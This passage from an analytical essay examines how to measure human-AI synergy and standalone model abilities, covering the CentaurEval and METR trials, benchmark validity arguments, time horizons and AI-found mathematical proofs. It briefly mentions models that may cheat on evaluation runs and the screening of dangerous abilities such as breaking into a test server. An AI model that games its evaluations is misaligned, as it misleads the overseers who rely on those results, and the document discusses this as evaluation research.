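Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, which agrees with the nursing experiment. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that explanations failed because participants had no chance to learn from them. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the review included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after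 each case.

Berger and colleagues grouped the same results by whether participants received feedback and explanations. The brackets contain 95 per cent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Synergy (*g*) | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

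The idea is plausible. An explanation shows someone which features the AI used, and feedback shows her whether using them led to the right answer. After enough cases, she may learn that the AI is reliable with one kind of patient and unreliable with another. The players in Bansal's game learned Marvin's weaknesses this way.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and Berger and colleagues describe their re-analysis as "by no means definitive". The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks in which the AI's mistakes were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with each characteristic that Vaccaro's team had recorded,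 but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

Even if feedback works, many people who use AI get little of it. A nurse may learn within hours whether a patient deteriorated, but a bank employee may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan, and will never learn whether the applicants she rejected would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. An employer could provide some practice with old cases whose outcomes are known.

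### Programming tasks chosen to need both

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 templates for programming tasks that neither a person nor a model should be able to do well alone. They made the tasks hard for models with vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, and hard for people with repetitive work, unfamiliar techniques and a 60-minute limit. The paper takes its name from Haupt and Brynjolfsson's centaur evaluations and uses distributed cognition to justify treating the programmer and the model as one unit.

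Forty-five computer science students and recent graduates each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The researchers also ran Copilot by itself on 450 versions of the tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if the program passed every test.

| | Attempts passed | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 3 of 450 | 0.67% | 0.23 to 1.94 |
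| People alone | 17 of 90 | 18.89% | 12.1 to 28.2 |
| People with Copilot | 28 of 90 | 31.11% | 22.5 to 41.3 |

The first row partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a template only if a standard model solved no more than 5 per cent of its versions and none of a group of leading models solved more than 10 per cent. The 0.67 per cent therefore does not measure how good Copilot was at programming, and the pair was almost certain to beat that score.

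The comparison between people with and without Copilot is more informative. The same people worked under both conditions in a balanced order, and the improvement of 12 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). It was largest on the hardest tasks, where passes rose from 2 to 7 out of 30. But Luo and colleagues also designed the tasks to be slow without AI, so an employer can't use this result to predict the improvement in ordinary programming work.

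Pairs also used more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) than Copilot did alone, about 2.2 million per task compared with 0.5 million. The extra tokens probably do not explain the pairs' higher score, since allowing Copilot ten attempts raised its success rate only to 3.11 per cent.

Fifty-one per cent of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed. Luo and colleagues conclude that models are becoming "co-reasoning partners". The work may have felt that way, but showing that the AI's ideas caused the success would require comparing people who received such proposals with people who received only help writing the code.

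The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues accept that better ones may be able to do some of the tasks alone. Those tasks would then no longer need a person and a model working together, so any synergy researchers measure this way is specific to one generation of models.

### Programmers working on their own projects

METR measured how long work took instead of how often people got it right. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The trial covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

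In one trial, programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them. The trial did not test AI working alone, so it could measure augmentation, which was negative, but not synergy.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on the time taken.

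METR thinks AI's real benefit was probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

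Withholding tasks from a trial can completely hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves her 32 hours out of 100. If she submits only those six, the trial will show no time saved.

Time has also become difficult to measure. A programmer can set an AI agent to work on a task and do something else while she waits, so the hours she records for it may not show how much attention she gave it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up meaningfully, but that this method of measuring the effect is now unreliable. The first conclusion is plausible, though it relies heavily on what participants told METR and on the likely direction of the bias.

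METR is considering several other designs. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop programmers from withholding the ones that suit AI, but the study would be less realistic because they would no longer be doing their own work. It could assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even more people might then refuse to join. Measuring augmentation requires people who will work without the model, and they become harder to recruit, and less typical, as more of their colleagues depend on AI.

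### How far a model's score predicts the pair's

A model's score is somewhat useful for predicting how well people will do with it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people gained more from AI when it outperformed them (*g* = 0.74) than when they outperformed it (*g* = 0.46). The change between METR's two trials is also consistent with better models helping people more, although the tools and the choice of tasks changed too. Large improvements to a model will probably benefit its users.

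The score is a much poorer guide to how large the benefit will be or which of several good models to choose. In the Oxford trial, a different model came first at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

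Command R+ was the worst at naming relevant conditions when tested alone and the most likely to mention one to a user, yet its users seem to have named the fewest. Some of these differences could be chance, and because all three models scored over 90 per cent alone, a relationship between their scores and their users' scores would be hard to detect. But the models differed more in how often they chose the right course of action alone, from 48.8 per cent for Llama 3 to 64.7 per cent for GPT-4o, and neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

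The limitation was different in the nursing experiment, where the algorithm worked directly from hospital records, so participants could not spoil its input. Their judgement followed its predictions closely, so the accuracy of the prediction for a particular patient was a fairly good guide to whether AI would help or harm. An overall accuracy score does not show how accurate the predictions are for each patient. Two algorithms with the same score could have very different effects if one of them made its mistakes on the patients whom nurses would otherwise have judged correctly.

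None of these studies tested enough models with the same people and tasks to work out a reliable conversion from one score to the other. That would take perhaps a dozen models, ranging from weak to very strong, with enough users for each. Researchers would also have to repeat the work for different kinds of task, since a conversion that holds when an algorithm reads hospital records may fail when a patient has to describe a headache.

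## What a test of the model alone can and cannot show

Nobody can yet reliably predict how well people will score when using a model from the model's own score. But standalone tests, in which no person takes part, have other uses. Some researchers treat a high score as evidence that a model thinks as people do, and safety teams use the tests to screen for what a model can do without human help. Guest tells researchers who compare models with people to "roundly reject benchmarks as meaningful". Her reasons are strong objections to treating a high score as evidence of humanlike thinking, but weak objections to screening.

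### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Guest worked out her argument about thinking with Andrea Martin, who studies language and the brain. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise a habit among neuroscientists who use neural networks as models of the brain. A team might train a network to recognise objects, find that its internal activity correlates with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures, and conclude that the network explains how people see. Guest and Martin set out the reasoning roughly like this:

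1. If a model correlates with data from people, it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with data from people.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary paper on neurons in the mouse brain that correlate with the price of a cryptocurrency. They also describe doctored pictures that look like a panda to people but are labeled a gibbon by a network. Such a network matches people on ordinary photographs even though it does not see as they do.

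Reversing the first premise makes it much more plausible, but then the conclusion no longer follows:

1. If a model works as people do, its behaviour will match theirs.
2. Its behaviour matches theirs.
3. Therefore, it works as people do.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and both show the right time, though one has clockwork inside and the other a microchip. Someone who opened the clockwork one to find out how the other worked would wrongly conclude that both need winding. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

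Guest later complained that psychological tests of models beg the question, which is an objection to the test rather than the inference. For example, a test might use a story in which Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and her brother moves it to a cupboard while she is out. A child who says that Anna will look in the drawer has probably worked out what Anna believes, but a model may have processed hundreds of such stories with their answers. A researcher who interprets the model's correct answer as a sign of the child's ability has to assume that the model reaches the answer in the same way as the child, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

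Neither argument shows that models do *not* think as people do, and that claim would need evidence too. Guest and Martin say that a model might be exactly like human cognition, but that a matching score cannot safely establish that it is.

### Better evidence than a matching score

Most empirical science reasons from an effect to its likely cause. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles is technically affirming the consequent, but she is reasoning well if she also considers what else could cause the rash. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. Guest and Martin recommend it but point out that it has the same logical form as the fallacy. They warn that it works only when researchers have good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that neuroscience does not have them yet.

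Probability theory shows how much a matching score is worth. Let H be the hypothesis that the model works as people do, and E the evidence that its score matches theirs. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction is the probability of the match if the model works as people do, divided by its probability if the model doesn't. For the two clocks, the right time is equally likely with either mechanism, so the fraction is 1 and we learn nothing about the mechanism from the dial. We would learn something from seeing a clock stop after a week without winding. Training rewards a language model for reproducing what people write, so a match is likely whatever the mechanism. If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.80, someone who gave the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance before seeing the match should raise that to only 54 per cent.

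Researchers can strengthen the evidence by changing the test so that rival explanations predict different answers. In the chocolate story, they could give the cupboard a glass door and have Anna look through it before she searches. A model that repeats the familiar answer will still answer "the drawer", while one that tracks what Anna knows will answer "the cupboard". Models suit this kind of experiment better than children do, because researchers can run thousands of versions on the same saved copy without one run affecting the next.

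When a model fails a test, the result can refute a particular claim that it resembles people, as the panda pictures do. Passing is less decisive because it rules out only the rival explanations that someone thought to test. Researchers can also disagree about what a failure shows. Guest and Martin report that some took the doctored pictures as a sign that networks learn very differently from people, while others found something human in the networks' mistakes.

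A stricter rule would discount behaviour altogether unless we know something about the system behind it. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, describes such a rule, which some scientists recommend because people tend to see minds everywhere. It holds that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless the system has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. Rushing makes the rule precise using degrees of belief. If C is the ability, B the behaviour and T the feature, the rule implies:

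P(C | B, not T) = P(C | not T)

If the feature is missing, the behaviour should not change our estimate. Other people, who have brains like ours, have such a feature. Under this rule, our estimate for a model depends entirely on what is inside it.

Researchers can look inside a model much more easily than inside a brain. A probing classifier can show that a model's internal numbers contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers can change the numbers. If altering the ones that seem to represent a plural subject makes the model write "is" instead of "are", the model was using them to choose the verb. Such experiments answer the objection that behaviour does not reveal the mechanism, because they test the mechanism directly.

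Studying a model's internal workings can show how the model does something, but a claim that people and the model share a mechanism also requires knowing how the brain does the same thing. Guest and Martin point out that nobody yet knows, or agrees on, what the brain's mechanisms are. A description that fits both can also be too general to explain anything about the brain. Their example is that a network transforms its inputs nonlinearly, which must be true of the brain as well. Studying the model can therefore sometimes show that people do something differently, but it can't yet show that people and models think alike in general.

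### Forecasting results in use

A researcher can reject every claim about human-like thinking and still use a benchmark to predict how useful a model will be. The joint tests give reason for caution about such predictions when users supply the information or choose among the model's suggestions, as in the Oxford trial. The type of task also matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although two had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

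A standalone score is most predictive when the model is used the way it was tested. If a program sorts a company's invoices overnight without anyone stepping in, its accuracy on last month's invoices is a good guide to its accuracy on next month's. No user follows or overrides its advice, so the model-only score f(K, 0) is also the score in use.

### Why screening needs standalone tests

AI agents often work with no user present. Testing such an agent jointly with a person would require inventing a role for someone who will not be there, and the result would describe that invented arrangement. If a chatbot sometimes runs unattended, its developers need a joint test for when a user is present and a standalone test for the rest of the time.

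Dangerous abilities need standalone tests even when people will usually work with the model. Suppose 200 volunteers without security training each spend an hour with a model, and none breaks into a test server. Their failure is weak evidence of what the model can do if they kept interrupting it or did not know what to ask for. If the same model breaks in by itself once someone gives it the server's address, then anyone who can type an address can do the same. The standalone score is therefore the least that the best-organised user could achieve, since a user can always step back and let the model work. An expert may get much further with the model than the model does alone, so evaluators also have to test the model with experts.

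A screen also gives firmer evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a failure may only show that the evaluators used the wrong instructions or tools. A test can also be too easy to show the limits of a very strong model. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit with the 38 tasks. METR still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misinterpreted subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

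In these tests, "unaided" means only that nobody helps the model while it is doing a task. People still do a good deal of the work. Evaluators choose the software that connects the model to its tools and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that several reviewers check runs in which a model may have cheated, and that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. For its screening of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) also used a questionnaire and an interview with the developer's researchers.

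### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The strongest challenge to treating people and their tools together as the AI system comes from models that need very little help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

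METR estimates it in several steps. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. In the usual form of the curve, a model with a time horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability:

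P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. The task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is shorter. If *b* were 1, it would be a quarter of *h*, or just under 7 hours for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

A 27-hour horizon means that the model is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are more like freelance contractors than people who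 have worked on a project for years.

The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons and found that their growth rate was robust but their lengths were less so. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is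 a tenfold increase.

A larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares estimates of time horizons with data on how AI companies use their own models. The estimates for 80 per cent success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated his estimates from a general index of benchmark scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion, though errors in conversion would have to be enormous to account for all of it.

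Even if both doubts are right, models don't always need a person's help. With a horizon of even 12 hours, a model can often finish more than a full day of skilled work without anyone stepping in. The test tasks are tidy, but so is plenty of programming, and companies can rearrange untidy work to suit a model.

### Whether parts of science resist automation

These results challenge two of Guest's claims. She writes that some parts of cognition, such as the human practice of science, cannot be automated, and that there are no machines without a human in the loop and never will be.

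Mathematics is a hard case for the claim about science. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published in October 2026, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If Guest means that machines cannot do any part of science, this proof is a counterexample, since finding proofs is a large part of mathematics.

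She could mean only that machines cannot do all of it, a weaker claim that the evidence on judgement somewhat supports for now. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a research direction is worthwhile.

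That is a limit on current training, but it does not prove that the work cannot be automated, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The argument by van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like behaviour is intractable does not support Guest's case here, because a machine does not have to resemble a mathematician to find a correct proof.

### What people did in one proof

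Guest's claim that no machine is without a human in the loop is harder to refute, because people took part somewhere in every one of these proofs. The important question is how much they did. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 722 papers that OpenAI released earlier in October, with results on 372 open problems. One of the best-documented results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The nontrivial zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved, in 199 pages, that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing slice at the edge.

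Choosing the problem took almost no skill by 2026. Mathematicians had been asking where the zeros lie since 1859, and anyone could have copied the question from a textbook. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems, which is closer to working through a list than to judging what deserves attention. AI systems have even ranked the top 500 open problems. But the model relied on generations of work by mathematicians to find out which questions were important.

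The set-up's contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff built the model, gave it instructions and paid for the computing. An average result in the batch used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The zeta proof did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more computing. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. A prompt may merely state the problem or may suggest an approach, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the mathematics people supplied for the other proofs.

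People's work has changed most clearly in checking. The zeta proof has a Lean version, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Here the statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, so a mathematician can read those lines instead of 199 pages. Writing the formal version used to be slow work for specialists, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reported in November that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs is changing the field.

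The other papers needed more attention. Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the batch matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, but these changes show that checking still affected which results stood.

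Understanding a proof may take months after it is published. The mathematician Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called the zeta result "a very strong intermediate result" of a kind nobody had expected to see proved separately from the full hypothesis. That assessment did not come from the model's proof. When OpenAI later announced results that included local smoothing, it called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The experts also advised on how to release the results. This need for human understanding is the strongest evidence for Guest's side, since a proof does more for mathematics when people understand it and can build on it. But understanding a proof that a machine has found is a separate task from finding it.

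### When a person's involvement matters

Guest writes that only a person can decide to turn a computer off and on again. A program that automatically restarts a frozen server looks like a counterexample, but she could reply that a person wrote the program. The same reply applies to every machine, so it cannot distinguish an alarm clock from a machine that proves theorems.

Saying that a person is involved somewhere is informative when it identifies someone whose work changes the result, but not when it would be true however much or little the person did. People can affect a system even when it acts without their input at each step. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in its cybersecurity tests found that they were partly caused by a test set-up that people had misconfigured.

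Measuring the marginal value of human time, ∂f/∂L, would be a better test than checking whether people were involved. For each stage of a task, researchers would keep the model and the computing budget fixed, vary how long people spend on that stage, and record how much the result changes. OpenAI could try this on the roughly 3,600 problems for which its model produced no result. Mathematicians would spend an hour on each problem suggesting an approach, and the model would try again both with and without the suggestion. If the suggestions led to 400 extra proofs, each hour of a mathematician's time would add about 0.11 proofs on average. If they led to none, there would be little reason to count the mathematicians as part of the system that finds the proofs.

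Researchers should measure the value of a person's time beyond the minimum needed to state the problem and start the program. There is no result without that first minute, so including it would make human time look very valuable, even though almost anyone could supply it and a second minute of the same work would add nothing. Researchers should also check whether a skilled person's time is worth more than a novice's.

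METR has piloted a way to collect such data. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave participants eight hours of active work to make a program for training models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Counting only active hours avoids a problem in METR's earlier trials, in which programmers did other things while their agents worked. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

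The speed-up alone does not show whether people are becoming less important. If the result stopped improving after 4.4 hours with the newer model, further human time would add nothing. If it kept improving quickly, each hour of human time might add more than before. Plotting the result against active hours for each model, starting from zero, would distinguish these cases.

The test assigns no value to training-time labour, such as that of raters and the volunteers who wrote Mathlib, because it is already part of the model and its tools. A supervisor's time may also have almost no effect on average but still prevent a rare disaster, so researchers would need to include the model's worst cases, as in Joint Activity Testing.

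More importantly, f measures performance on a task that someone has already chosen, so it cannot show the value of choosing a better one. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the questions that people pick with those that models pick, and judge which led to more useful work. METR's request for new evaluations was a small version of that comparison. Its staff found none of the models' designs useful, so people's time still matters a great deal in deciding what to measure.
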